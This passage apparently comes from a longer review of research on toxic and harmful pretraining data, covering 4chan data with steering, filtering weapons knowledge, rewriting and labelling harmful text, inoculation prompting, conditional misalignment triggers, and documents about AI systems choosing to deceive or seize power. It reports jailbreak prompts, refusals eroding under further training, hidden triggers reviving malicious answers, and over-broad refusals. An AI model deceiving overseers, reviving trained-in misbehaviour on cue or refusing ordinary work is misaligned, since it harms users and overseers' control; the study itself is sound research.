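More 4chan text helped only up to a point. After DPO, the ToxiGen score fell from 38.9 with no 4chan text to 33.9 with 5%, 27.5 with 10% and 26.9 with 15%, then rose to 29.3 with 20%. With steering, the best share was 10%. Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the right share for their own models by experiment, and they don't recommend 25%.

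These results support a version of Meta's claim. Li and colleagues gave every model the same correction and measured the result, so they did not test how many examples each model needed. But if the same training brings one model closer to a given standard than another, the first model would probably need less training to reach it.

### What else could explain the benefit

The model with 10% 4chan text also processed about a tenth more text in total. Li and colleagues compared models trained on equal numbers of tokens, but only on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where scores ranged from 31.2% to 32.8%, and not on toxicity. Still, it is hard to believe that a tenth more of just any text would have halved the steered model's toxicity score.

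Forum posts are also shorter and more informal than most web pages, and they are addressed to other people. Perhaps the models benefited from reading conversation, and a polite forum would have worked as well. Wang and colleagues found some evidence against this in their experiment with Reddit comments, where harmless comments alone did not help their model recognise toxicity. But they did not test whether harmless comments make a model easier to correct, and Li and colleagues did not include a polite forum.

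The effect of DPO may have a simpler explanation than entanglement. The preference data consisted of general examples of better and worse answers, with no special focus on toxicity, and it barely changed the C4 model. A model trained on 4chan can probably distinguish its style from that of ordinary web pages, and training on helpful answers may just move the model away from the 4chan style. But that would only reduce its toxicity to about the level of the C4 model, and it fell much lower. Perhaps the model had also learned to group the milder abuse in C4 with 4chan, so that DPO reduced both together, which would be a real benefit of training on clear examples of toxic text.

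If 4chan text helps a model separate toxicity from other concepts, as the entanglement explanation holds, steering should do less damage to the ordinary writing of a model trained on it. Li and colleagues measured this damage by the loss on ordinary web text. Weak steering raised the loss by 0.03 in both models. Medium steering raised it by 0.12 in the C4 model and 0.23 in the 10% model, and strong steering raised it by 0.28 and 0.61, respectively. Strong steering lowered the probability that the 10% model typically gave the correct next token from about 7.3% to 4.0%. At each strength, steering damaged the 10% model at least as much as the C4 model, contrary to the prediction.

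The 10% model still did well because it needed less steering. With weak steering it scored 16.3 on ToxiGen at a loss of 2.65, while the C4 model scored 19.8 at a loss of 2.88 even with strong steering. The advantage is less consistent on Real Toxicity Prompts. The 10% model with medium steering scored 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, which is about as good as the C4 model's 13.3 at 2.88 with strong steering. The figures show that steering against toxicity works better in a model trained partly on 4chan. They are weaker evidence that toxicity has become separate from everything else in the model, and Li and colleagues calculated entanglement only for the tiny models.

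Another of their tests raises a doubt about what the models had learned. They listed the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction in each model, and counted about 6 toxic ones for the C4 model and 11 for the 25% model. But the C4 model's list includes "Gay", and the 25% model's list includes "Jew" and "Jews". Both models may have partly confused abuse with mentions of the people who suffer it, as toxicity classifiers do. A model steered away from such a direction might avoid insulting Jews by avoiding any mention of them, and Perspective would still give it a good score.

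### Adding abuse and removing it

Li and colleagues treat C4 as almost entirely clean, but Perspective scores about a quarter of it above 0.5. They therefore compared a model that had processed some abuse with models that had processed much more, of a particularly vicious kind. A developer deciding whether to delete the worst 5% of web pages faces a different choice. The results give a reason to expect that deleting those pages would make the model harder to correct, but testing this directly would require filtering C4 and then correcting models trained on what was left.

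Leaving the abuse in also makes a model more dangerous if the correction fails or somebody undoes it. Li and colleagues drew partly on earlier research that found post-training bypasses what produces toxic text without deleting it, and that further training can easily bring the toxic behavior back. They reasoned that if developers can't remove a model's knowledge of toxicity, they might as well improve it. Someone else could conclude that developers should keep the knowledge out from the start.

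Which conclusion is better depends on who controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can keep the steering on. If people can download the model, they can leave the steering out, and a user of the 10% model would then get the version that scores 49.5. Li and colleagues also tried prompts meant to defeat the models' safeguards. Without steering, these prompts usually succeeded against both models. With strong steering, they succeeded less often, and somewhat less often against the 10% model than against the C4 model. However, 200 test prompts are too few to be confident of a difference that small.

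### Whether the correction lasts

Developers often train a model further after teaching it to refuse harmful requests, and this can weaken its refusals. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) tested whether the last text a model processes in pretraining affects how much they weaken. Six copies of a partly trained model with a billion parameters each finished pretraining on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. One copy got ordinary web pages. Another got harmful requests with unsafe draft answers, followed by criticism or a revised answer.

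The researchers then gave all six versions the same fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals, and afterwards the versions refused harmful requests about equally often. Next, the researchers applied DPO with examples of generally preferred answers. The web version's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points, and the safety version's fell by 24.0. In a separate test, the researchers trained both versions to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to safety. The web version's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety version's by 6.1.

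This is evidence for guided exposure, since every unsafe draft the model saw at the end of its training came with criticism. It is also evidence against relying on good principles alone. A version whose training ended with discussions of how AI models should behave kept no consistent advantage over the web version, even though those discussions contained more explicit refusals than the safety text. Perhaps a model also needs examples of what the principles forbid, but harmful examples can't be the whole explanation, because a version whose training ended with synthetic textbook material lost fewer refusals on some of the tests.

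The safety text also had to come last. When 500 million tokens of web text followed it, the model's refusal rate fell by about 36 points, compared with about 21 when the order was reversed. The benefit also shrank as the safety text became a smaller part of the training, from about 9 points after 49 billion tokens of earlier text to half a point after 4 trillion, which is closer to what developers use.

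The safety version also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two versions' answers were. The safety version seems to have kept a general habit of refusing, which is less useful than the ability to tell which requests to refuse. The experiment also shows that a model can be easy to correct in one respect and not in another. Li and colleagues found that training on UltraFeedback, a collection of preferred answers, made models less toxic, whereas Lu and colleagues found that it made them refuse less.

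### Dangerous knowledge

The strongest results in favour of filtering come from a different kind of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The simpler version of their filter deleted every document that contained at least two technical terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining collection. In a more careful version, which they used for the last part of training, a classifier reviewed the documents with two or more listed terms and kept many of the harmless ones.

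The models answered multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On the questions that a model couldn't guess from the options alone, the unfiltered model got 43.6% right and the carefully filtered one 33.9%, where chance would give 25%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering hardly affected general knowledge, as the unfiltered model scored 45.7% on MMLU and the filtered one 44.7%.

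The filtered models substantially resisted learning the missing subject from up to 300 million tokens of text about it, more than ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards could withstand. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. Training on encyclopaedia articles about other subjects soon made circuit breaking ineffective, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

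The filtered models lacked dangerous knowledge but could still understand and use it if someone gave it to them. They answered questions well when given the summary of a paper that contained the answer. Circuit breaking was better at preventing this, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with filtering.

These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that exposure helps a model avoid bad propensities, such as writing abuse or agreeing to harmful requests, but that developers can filter out precise knowledge. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly accepts that toxic text can help a model, but still allows for filtering on some technical subjects.

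Developers can find and remove precise facts, such as how to make a nerve agent, because they come from a few documents. A model can still put together an insult after filtering, because the words it needs appear everywhere. People are similar in that they can easily invent an insult without ever having heard one, but can't make a nerve agent without having read how, however much they want to.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea on two smaller models that other researchers had pretrained, one of them on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt through further training. When prompts included examples of a model complying with harmful requests, it also complied considerably more often, on average, than the other model. This fits the hypothesis, though both models had only 1.7 billion parameters.

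Some abuse depends on precise knowledge, however. Members of a forum may use an ordinary number as a code for a racist slogan, and nobody can work out its meaning from the number alone. A filter could probably stop a model from learning the code. The model would then never use it, but it would also fail to warn a user who had received a threatening message containing it. So even if O'Brien and colleagues are right, developers have to decide whether they want the model to lack the knowledge. The answer is usually yes for weapon recipes but often no for hateful vocabulary.

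O'Brien and colleagues mostly measured whether models could answer questions, while Li and colleagues measured how toxic models were after correction. Neither group compared a propensity with a body of knowledge under the same conditions. It would help to know whether a model that lacks some body of knowledge is also harder to correct when someone asks about that subject.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

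Rathi and Radford tested this with medicine. They trained 1.8-billion-parameter models, some of them pretrained without medical content, to give one-sentence refusals to common health questions and answer other requests normally. Then they gave the models new questions of both kinds. If models have to know a subject before they can learn to refuse questions about it, the filtered models should have done worse.

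The model trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other requests. The model trained with loss masking, which had still used the medical words as context, refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model trained with whole medical documents deleted did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

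Rathi and Radford think that removal helped because medical words are unfamiliar to a filtered model, so it can still recognise medical text and learn to refuse it. This may also explain why deleting documents worked less well. Only about 23% of the documents in their collection had no medical words, so most of those left after filtering still contained some. Health questions would therefore have been partly familiar to a model trained on them.

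When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, removal again worked best. Deleting documents did better than before and only slightly worse than no filtering. The earlier poor result for deletion may therefore depend partly on how the researchers taught the refusals.

If their explanation is right, the model has learned to refuse questions on unfamiliar subjects rather than medical questions in particular. It might also refuse a harmless question about Byzantine coins if its training data contained nothing about them. The ordinary requests in the test were mostly on familiar subjects, so they would not reveal this. A developer would also struggle to teach such a model to answer questions about neurology but refuse those about infectious disease, because the filtered models had trouble telling the two apart.

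A model that refuses too broadly may be acceptable for dangerous knowledge, but this is unlikely to work for toxicity, since people make insults out of familiar words.

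## Whether rewriting or labelling toxic text beats removing it

If removing toxic text makes a model worse at recognising abuse, and keeping it makes the model more abusive, a developer might prefer to rewrite or label the text instead. Suppose a forum post calls refugees vermin. The developer could replace it with a passage reporting that someone compared refugees to vermin and explaining that people have often used such comparisons to excuse violence. Or the developer could keep the post and put a "toxic" label in front of it. Rewriting is closer to Johnson's approach, and labelling to Newman's.

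In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues tested deleting, rewriting and labelling harmful text in the training data of models with 1.7 billion parameters. They concluded that deletion alone makes a model less safe, and that training it on harmful material with guidance makes it much safer.

### Turning harmful pages into lessons

They first scored web pages from 0 (safe for everyone) to 5 (overtly harmful). GPT-4o-mini scored a sample, and two cheaper classifiers scored the rest. The researchers kept the higher of the two classifiers' scores because they would rather flag a harmless page than miss a harmful one.

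The scale is strict enough that a mild swear word, a mention of alcohol or a tame romantic scene scores 1. Sarcasm or a passing reference to politics or religion can score 2. Prejudiced remarks about social groups score 3, slurs 4, and violent threats 5.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 as podcasts, textbook chapters, conversations between parent and child, or similar formats. Its instructions were to keep all the ideas, explain why the sensitive ones are sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. One version of the instructions warns that students have "malleable minds", which was Plato's reason for keeping bad stories from children, but also says that "avoidance is not a solution to safe upbringing".

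One of the original pages shows a postcard of a lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920. According to the caption, two of the Black victims are still hanging and a third is on the ground, and postcards like this were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child who has seen the picture asks a parent what is happening in it. The parent explains that it comes from a painful part of the country's history, connects it with racism, and says everyone deserves kindness.

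The original page is a plain report of a terrible event and contains no abuse. Its most instructive detail is that the postcards were popular, which means that many people wanted a picture of a murder as a keepsake. The part of the conversation that Maini and colleagues print omits this detail, along with the place and the date, and blames the lynchings on "some people". A model trained on it would learn that lynching was wrong, but would learn less about how a community could come to enjoy it. Earlier instructions asked for a summary without explicit details, and the results left out even more, so the researchers revised the instructions.

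A language model turned each page that scored 4 or 5 into a conversation in which someone asks for something harmful and an assistant politely refuses and explains why. Llama then turned the conversations into articles about ethics, which the researchers call moral education.

The researchers also tried labelling harmful passages by inserting a special token meaning "potentially unsafe" at random points, so that it made up about 5% of each passage. A model trained this way tends to predict the token when a text is becoming harmful. While the model writes, a program considers several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to the token, and continues with the most probable of the rest.

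### Compliance after harmless training

Each model then received nearly the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards, the ordinary model and the models with safety pretraining complied with almost no harmful requests. Because even harmless training can weaken refusals, the researchers next trained the models on school maths problems. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with.

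| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after maths training |
|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus harm labels and label-guided writing | about 8% |

The model trained only on the safest pages did worse than the model trained on everything. Adding rewritten pages lowered the rate by 10.2 percentage points, adding refusals lowered it by another 8.5, and adding moral education lowered it by another 5.1. Moral education therefore brought the smallest of the three gains, although Maini and colleagues write that it brought the largest. The model that included it did have the lowest rate up to that point.

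The difference already existed before post-training. When the researchers gave the models the beginnings of harmful texts to continue, the attack success rate was 44% for the ordinary model and 11% for the safety-pretrained one. The new pretraining text did little harm to general ability, and average scores on nine standard tests stayed between 42.7% and 43.5%. It is less clear whether the models refused harmless requests more often. Maini and colleagues mention a modest increase in such refusals in their introduction, but report none in their test of 300 harmless questions on controversial subjects.

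They explain the results by saying that a model that has never processed unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. They write that safety is about careful exposure and instruction, "not about censorship."

### Exposure or good manners

The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is evidence against a severe kind of exclusion. A developer who keeps only pages that score 0 removes abuse, but also much of what people write about drinking, romance, religion and politics. Apertus's developers removed only the most toxic 5% of documents in each language. Maini and colleagues report no model trained on pages that scored 0 to 3, which would be closer to ordinary filtering. Their strictly filtered model may have done badly because it lacked text about ordinary human trouble, in which case restoring only the slurs and threats would not have helped.

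The benefit of rewriting could also come from imitating Llama rather than from exposure to vice. Llama wrote more than 100 billion tokens of new text, and Meta had already trained it to be a careful assistant. A model trained on that much of its prose may pick up its manner, whatever the subject. The researchers could have tested this by having Llama rewrite an equal number of pages about gardening or football in the same formats. If the attack success rate had fallen just as far, the benefit would not have depended on the rewritten accounts of lynching and fraud.

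This problem is worse for the refusals. In a typical one, somebody asks for help with hacking and an assistant declines, which is almost exactly what the test measures. Practice at this very likely helps, so the improvement is weak evidence about whether a model needs to know what hackers do.

The two smaller models that O'Brien and colleagues tried to corrupt through further training came from Maini and colleagues, and the filtered one was not consistently more resistant. This training, five passes over 3,900 examples of complying with harmful requests, was a harsher test than training on school maths. A model's habit of refusing might survive unrelated training but not training meant to break it. However, O'Brien and colleagues describe the model only as filtered for toxic and harmful text and don't mention rewriting, so their result is better evidence about filtering than about rewriting.

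Maini and colleagues also measured only whether models comply with harmful requests, not whether they recognise abuse. Rewriting seems less likely to help with recognition, because if every sentence has to be safe on its own, the new text can't quote an insult. The model then learns that cruel messages exist without learning how they are worded. Longpre and colleagues' most heavily filtered model did worst on hateful messages that people had written to fool a classifier. A parent's gentle explanation of racism would probably do little to help a model recognise such messages. Mill made a similar complaint about teachers who state an opponent's view in their own words. With rewriting, a model supplies those words and may soften them.

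### Rewriting that keeps the meaning

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* gives evidence for deleting toxic text rather than rewriting it. Deletion significantly reduced bias in its small models, which were trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child has encountered by the age of 13. The researchers also had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences while preserving their meaning, and dropped the few it couldn't clean up. Rewriting slightly improved general performance but reduced bias surprisingly little.

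The researchers suggest that the rewritten sentences may have brought in Llama's own style and biases. Another possible problem is that the rewrites kept the original meaning. Their tests check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to one that goes against the stereotype. Rewriting "Women are too stupid to drive" as "Women tend to be less capable drivers" removes the insult but keeps the stereotype. Maini and colleagues asked for an explanation of what was wrong with an idea, which a polite paraphrase doesn't provide.

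Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, use a more elaborate method that also tries to preserve meaning:

1. They ask a language model to rewrite a toxic text.
2. They train a second, small model on hate speech. While the first model writes, they lower the probability of the words that the hateful model favours most strongly by comparison.
3. They repeat the rewriting with different amounts of randomness, which gives them several versions.
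4. They choose the version with the highest score.

The score of a version y of an original text a is

Score(a, y) = λ(1 − t(y)) + (1 − λ)s(a, y)

t(y) is the toxicity score, from 0 to 1, that a classifier gives the new version, and s(a, y) measures how similar the two texts are in meaning. λ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much low toxicity counts compared with similarity.

Suppose the original is the post about refugees and λ is 0.5. One version says that refugees bring problems wherever they go. Its toxicity is rated 0.1 and its similarity to the original is 0.8, so it scores 0.85. Another version says that comparing refugees to vermin is cruel. The classifier rates its toxicity at 0.3 because it contains the word "vermin", and its similarity is 0.7, so it scores 0.70. The method would choose the politely stated prejudice over the criticism. These numbers are invented, but nothing in the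 formula rewards a version for rejecting the original claim.

When Shao and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on their rewritten hate speech, the probability that it would write at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 42% to 18%. On three larger models, the method also did better than the others they tried. They compared it with special prompts and other ways of making models less toxic, but not with deleting the hate speech. All four models had already finished pretraining on ordinary text, so the experiment tests correcting a model after pretraining rather than training one on rewritten text from the start. The classifier that helped choose the rewritten versions also scored the models' output, which may make the method look more effective than it is.

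### Labels in the training text

Labelling keeps the original words, so a model can learn what abuse looks like, but it learns to expect abuse mainly after a particular mark. If every text x carries a label of "good" or "bad", its overall probability is

P(x) = P(good) P(x | good) + P(bad) P(x | bad)

Labelled pretraining teaches the model P(x | good) and P(x | bad) separately, while ordinary pretraining teaches it only their weighted sum. A developer can therefore put the "good" label before everything the model writes, so that it samples only from P(x | good). The model has still learned P(x | bad), and anyone who can supply the "bad" label can sample from it.

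In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) compared labelling with filtering in several models, most with 357 million or 1.3 billion parameters. They scored passages for toxicity with Perspective and added labels such as "This is a toxic post" to 90% of those that scored at least 0.5. They labelled 90% of the passages that scored below 0.1 as non-toxic. For the filtered models, they replaced the toxic passages, about 4% of the total, with harmless ones.

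With the non-toxic label in the prompt, the labelled models were 61% less likely than ordinary models to write something toxic in 25 attempts. Filtering reduced this probability by only 17%. But most of the benefit came from using the label in the prompt, which added about 54 percentage points to the reduction. Without it, the labelled models apparently did no better than the filtered ones, because they had been trained to follow a label rather than to avoid toxic text by default.

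Labelling had no such advantage in recognising offensive text. Average scores rose by 1.3% with labels and by 2.5% with filtering. In a larger model, with 8.3 billion parameters, they rose by 12.7% with labels and 11.5% with filtering. The replacement passages may explain why filtering, surprisingly, did not weaken recognition. When Prabhumoye and colleagues deleted whole toxic documents from the training data of a 357-million-parameter model without replacing them, its average score fell by 8%. These documents were only 2.5% of the total, which seems too little for the loss of text alone to have caused such a large fall. Some of them may have been particularly useful, or the model may have done badly by chance.

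Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, put a "good" or "bad" token before each sentence instead of each passage. Their models were very small, with 124 million parameters. An ordinary model's output had an average toxicity score of 0.0141. The model trained with labels averaged 0.0011 when writing after the "good" token, about a thirteenth as much. Of the methods they compared, which included filtering, labelling gave the best balance between low toxicity and general ability.

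Korbak and colleagues found that labelling individual sentences worked much better than labelling whole documents. This makes sense for fiction. In the novel where a man humiliates his wife at dinner, a developer could label his insult as bad and the guests' embarrassment as good.

Labels give little guidance, however. Newman's students would discuss a book with a teacher who could explain what was wrong with a character and what was admirable, whereas a label records only a verdict. The classifier that supplies the verdict can also be wrong. If it flags "I am a gay man", a filter removes the sentence, but a labelling program teaches the model that it is toxic. Such mistakes might therefore do more harm in labelling than in deletion, at least to the people the sentence describes. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's bias against marginalised communities could affect their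 method.

### Telling a model that it was asked to misbehave

A label can also include the reason for somebody's bad behaviour. In the insecure-code experiment that Marks and colleagues compared to a school play, Jan Betley and others seemed to prevent the broad misbehaviour by having users request the code for educational purposes.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this into a general method. During training, they instruct the model to show the unwanted behaviour, then leave that instruction out when they use the model. In a harmless demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English.

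They then tried the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets known to make models misbehave broadly. The first contained insecure code, the second examples of cheating on tasks, and the third only odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour in all three cases. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the flaws in the code had no such effect, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

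Tan and colleagues think the method works because the instruction makes the bad answer less surprising. The loss formula suggests why this would help. If a model gives a word the probability p, training pushes up that word's score in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose the first word of a malicious answer has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.6 with it. The instruction then lowers 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.40, so training changes the model less. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, supports this explanation. It reports that instructions that bring out the bad behaviour more strongly before training leave less of it afterwards.

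The name recalls McGuire's experiments, but McGuire refuted the objections he showed his students. Here the model learns to produce the bad answers itself, at full strength, and nobody explains what is wrong with them. This method is the closest of those discussed here to practising vice. The instruction serves more to excuse the bad answers than to condemn them, because the model is only doing what it was told. The method also leaves some bad behaviour in place, since the models trained on insecure code continued to write it.

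### When a label brings the behaviour back

If a model learns to misbehave only in a certain context, something similar to that context may bring the misbehaviour back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) revisited the experiment on educational requests. They tested GPT-4.1 with questions that contained cues from the training, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes, and the model showed significant broad misbehaviour. The earlier tests had missed it because their questions didn't resemble the training examples.

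Inoculation instructions had the same weakness. After training, the original instruction brought the bad behaviour back, and so did harmless instructions with a similar form, even some that meant the opposite. A model that learned to lie when told to lie might therefore lie again when told to be honest. The effect was weaker when the model had trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning, but it didn't disappear.

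A model can also treat an ordinary subject as a label. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. The 20% that were for fish contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no malicious answers to general questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were malicious, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

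This is a problem for removal too, because a filter that misses some bad examples leaves them scattered among good ones. When 20% of GPT-4o's training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful answers, it gave malicious answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. The rate rose to 22.3% with instructions to format its answers like code. Training on 10,000 good examples after the bad ones also left some misbehaviour. But all these experiments trained models on examples of the assistant's own answers, so they may exaggerate the effect of a few vicious web pages in pretraining.

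Dubiński and colleagues still think such methods can be worth using because they lower the rate of misbehaviour even when the cues are present. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the prompts that most strongly revive the suppressed behaviour produce internal activity more like that produced by the original instruction. Developers could use this similarity to predict which prompts are dangerous and choose which to test before releasing a model.

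A fuller explanation might make a label harder to confuse with something else. O'Brien and colleagues included such explanations in their "quarantine" documents. In one, a man with pain in his jaw and a heavy left arm asks an AI system what to do. The system, in quarantine mode, suggests rest and ibuprofen. A researcher then explains in a note that the answer plays down a possible heart attack, and that outside quarantine the system would tell him to get emergency help.

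About 300 million tokens of these long explanations reduced later misbehaviour, but an ordinary two-sentence inoculation instruction did better at preventing risky advice and about as well at preventing other misconduct. The explanations cover what is wrong with the advice, but they also include permission to give it in a special setting. A teacher who wants pupils to be honest doesn't usually tell them where they may lie, so these explanations differ in an important way from a good teacher's.

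Labels that mark a claim as false raise a similar worry. Suppose a developer puts "The following is false" before a claim that a herbal tea cures diabetes. Training makes the claim more probable after that warning, but it may also make the model more likely to link the tea with the cure when the warning is absent. The tests using instructions with opposite meanings give some reason for concern, since the models seem to have responded more to the form of the words than to their meaning. But those tests were about conduct, and a model might handle factual claims better. Researchers could train a model on invented claims, half of them labelled false, and later ask it about all of them without the labels. If the model affirmed the labelled claims as often as the others, labelling would be a poor way to teach it about error.

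### Early or late guidance

Labels worked better in two experiments when they were present from the start. In Korbak and colleagues' experiment, a model that had labels throughout its 3.3 billion tokens of pretraining was much less toxic than models that learned from unlabelled text first and then trained on 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens with labels. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, the attack success rate after maths training was about 8% with labels in pretraining and about 30% with labels only in post-training.

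Maini and colleagues reach a conclusion close to Plato's view of dyed wool. They compare a model to an onion and suggest that later training can peel away risks near the surface, but not what the model absorbed early. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the amount of labelled text matters rather than the timing, since a model that has labels from the start processes far more of it.

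The experiment by Lu and colleagues, which held the amount constant, suggests the opposite. Their models kept more of their refusals when pretraining ended with criticised unsafe drafts than when web pages followed the drafts. These findings may be compatible. Labels from the start could prevent a model from learning abuse as an ordinary way to talk, while lessons near the end are followed by less training that could overwrite them. If so, a developer could label toxic text throughout and save the most explicit lessons for last.

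None of these experiments tests Plato's advice, which was to form good character before introducing vice. Maini and colleagues say that children likewise start in protected surroundings and meet difficult subjects later, with help, but they don't report what happens when a model receives the same texts in a different order. A direct test would give one model clean text first and labelled abuse later, and another the same texts in reverse order. If both models were equally safe and equally good at recognising abuse, a developer would have no reason to follow Plato's order.

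## Whether examples of good conduct do the work instead

Most experiments on guided exposure change two things at once. Maini and colleagues' moral education, for example, added text about harmful requests along with good answers to those requests, so the answers alone may have produced the improvement.

Stories for children raise the same difficulty. Suppose a boy reads a story in which a girl called Mara sits with a new pupil after her classmates mock his accent. If the boy is kinder the next week, he may have learned how much mockery hurts, or he may just be copying Mara. To find out, his teacher could give another boy a version in which Mara sits with the new pupil but nobody mocks him.

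If the benefit comes from acquaintance with vice, the version without mockery should help less. If it comes from the example of good conduct, that version should help about as much, and making Mara's behaviour more admirable should help more than making the mockery more vivid. The two might also depend on each other, because the mockery shows the boy when kindness is most needed.

Examples of good conduct can't explain every result in favour of exposure. The 4chan posts that Li and colleagues used in training presumably contained few admirable replies, yet they made models easier to correct. But that experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit of guided exposure comes from the vice rather than the guidance.

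### Documents about good and bad AI systems

The experiments in *Alignment Pretraining* varied what models learned about the conduct of AI systems. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and tested them with 4,174 questions. Each question describes a situation and offers a good and a bad action. In one question, an AI system is designing its successor and can either make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the current system's goals. The researchers call the share of bad choices the misalignment rate.

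The researchers based 2,671 of the questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety. For each, they had language models write thousands of documents, such as news reports, lectures and science fiction, about an AI system in a similar situation. The system acts well in half of the documents and badly in the other half. The good documents made up about 1% of one model's training data, and another model's data included the bad ones. For a third model, the researchers used a word list to remove nearly all text about AI, about 9% of the data, and replaced it with other web text.

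The model with ordinary training data chose the bad action 45% of the time. The bad documents raised this rate to 51%, while filtering lowered it to 31% and the good documents lowered it to 9%. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. On these, the good documents lowered the rate from 40% to 6% and filtering lowered it to 22%, but the bad documents made no difference. Good examples affected the models more than bad ones did, and their effect carried over better to new questions.

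All the models then received the same post-training. When the researchers told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time and the model with good documents 9%. The model that had processed bad documents throughout its training now did better than the ordinary one, at 21%, which resembles the 4chan result. But models that received the bad documents only near the end of pretraining did worse than the ordinary one, at 42% and 43%. Bad examples may make later correction easier when they come early, and there may be less time to correct their effects when they come late. However, the model that received them throughout training also processed about ten times as many.

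### The same good documents on filtered data

The researchers also added the good documents to the filtered data, which is like giving a boy the story without the mockery. The table shows misalignment rates on the article-based questions.

| When the model received the good documents | Ordinary data | Filtered data | Ordinary data, after post-training | Filtered data, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
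| Never | 44.7% | 30.9% | 33.5% | 27.7% |
| Throughout | 9.2% | 4.2% | 9.3% | 7.3% |
| Last tenth of training only | 6.0% | 2.3% | 13.8% | 12.6% |
| Last hundredth only | 0.9% | 2.8% | 9.4% | 12.4% |

The good documents reduced the rate from 31% to 4% even in the filtered models, which suggests that they can work without ordinary text about dangerous AI. After post-training, filtering made a difference of only a few points, and not always in the same direction.

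For this reason, the researchers don't recommend filtering out discussion of AI risk. They argue that the benefit is too small to justify the difficulty of filtering at scale and the risk of losing useful text. Their word list removed documents that merely mentioned large language models. A model trained without such documents would give poor advice to an official who asked how AI systems can go wrong.

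The table also shows that, after post-training, half a billion tokens of good documents in the last 1% of training worked about as well on ordinary data as 5 billion spread throughout. Developers could therefore add good examples to a model they have already pretrained. Putting them in the last 10% worked less well, which is hard to explain if adding them later always helps or always hurts.

These results favour the good-conduct explanation, but the good documents contain a lot of vice. In many of them, the AI system considers deceiving people or seizing power before deciding against it, and the document explains why. So the filtered model still learned about deception, from documents in which an AI system rejects it. The experiment suggests that a model can do without unguided exposure to vice if it has enough guided exposure, but it doesn't show that a model can do without both.

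The researchers also tried milder examples. They had old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a cheerful and loyal AI companion, and added these to the filtered data near the end of training. The novels helped much less than the documents about dilemmas. A defender of exposure could attribute this to the companion seldom being tempted to do wrong. It could also be because most of a novel is about other things, or because the researchers had written the dilemma documents to match the test questions.

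### Whether the subject matters more than the example

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. After pretraining, one copy trained on 340 million tokens of the good documents and another on the same amount of the bad ones. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

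On the multiple-choice questions, the copy trained on good documents did best and the copy trained on bad documents did worst, but the differences were small. In seven tests of conversation, both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. In the one that measured concern for people's long-term welfare, the copy trained on bad documents did better than the copy trained on good ones. The three copies did about equally well on average in tests that required carrying out tasks, such as coding problems the model could pass only by cheating.

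OpenAI's researchers suggest that both kinds of document made AI misconduct more prominent, so the model learned good behaviour more readily in later training. If so, a story in which Mara joins in the mockery might help the boy almost as much, because it would also make him think about how people treat newcomers.

The bad documents did more than show bad conduct, though. One is a news report about an AI monitor that notices a security flaw and keeps quiet, and it discusses why the monitor did so and what this means for safety. Such a report is closer to guided exposure than to a forum where people enjoy being cruel. Also, the third copy received no extra text, so the experiment doesn't rule out that other thoughtful documents would have had the same effect.

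### Good answers and the reasons for them

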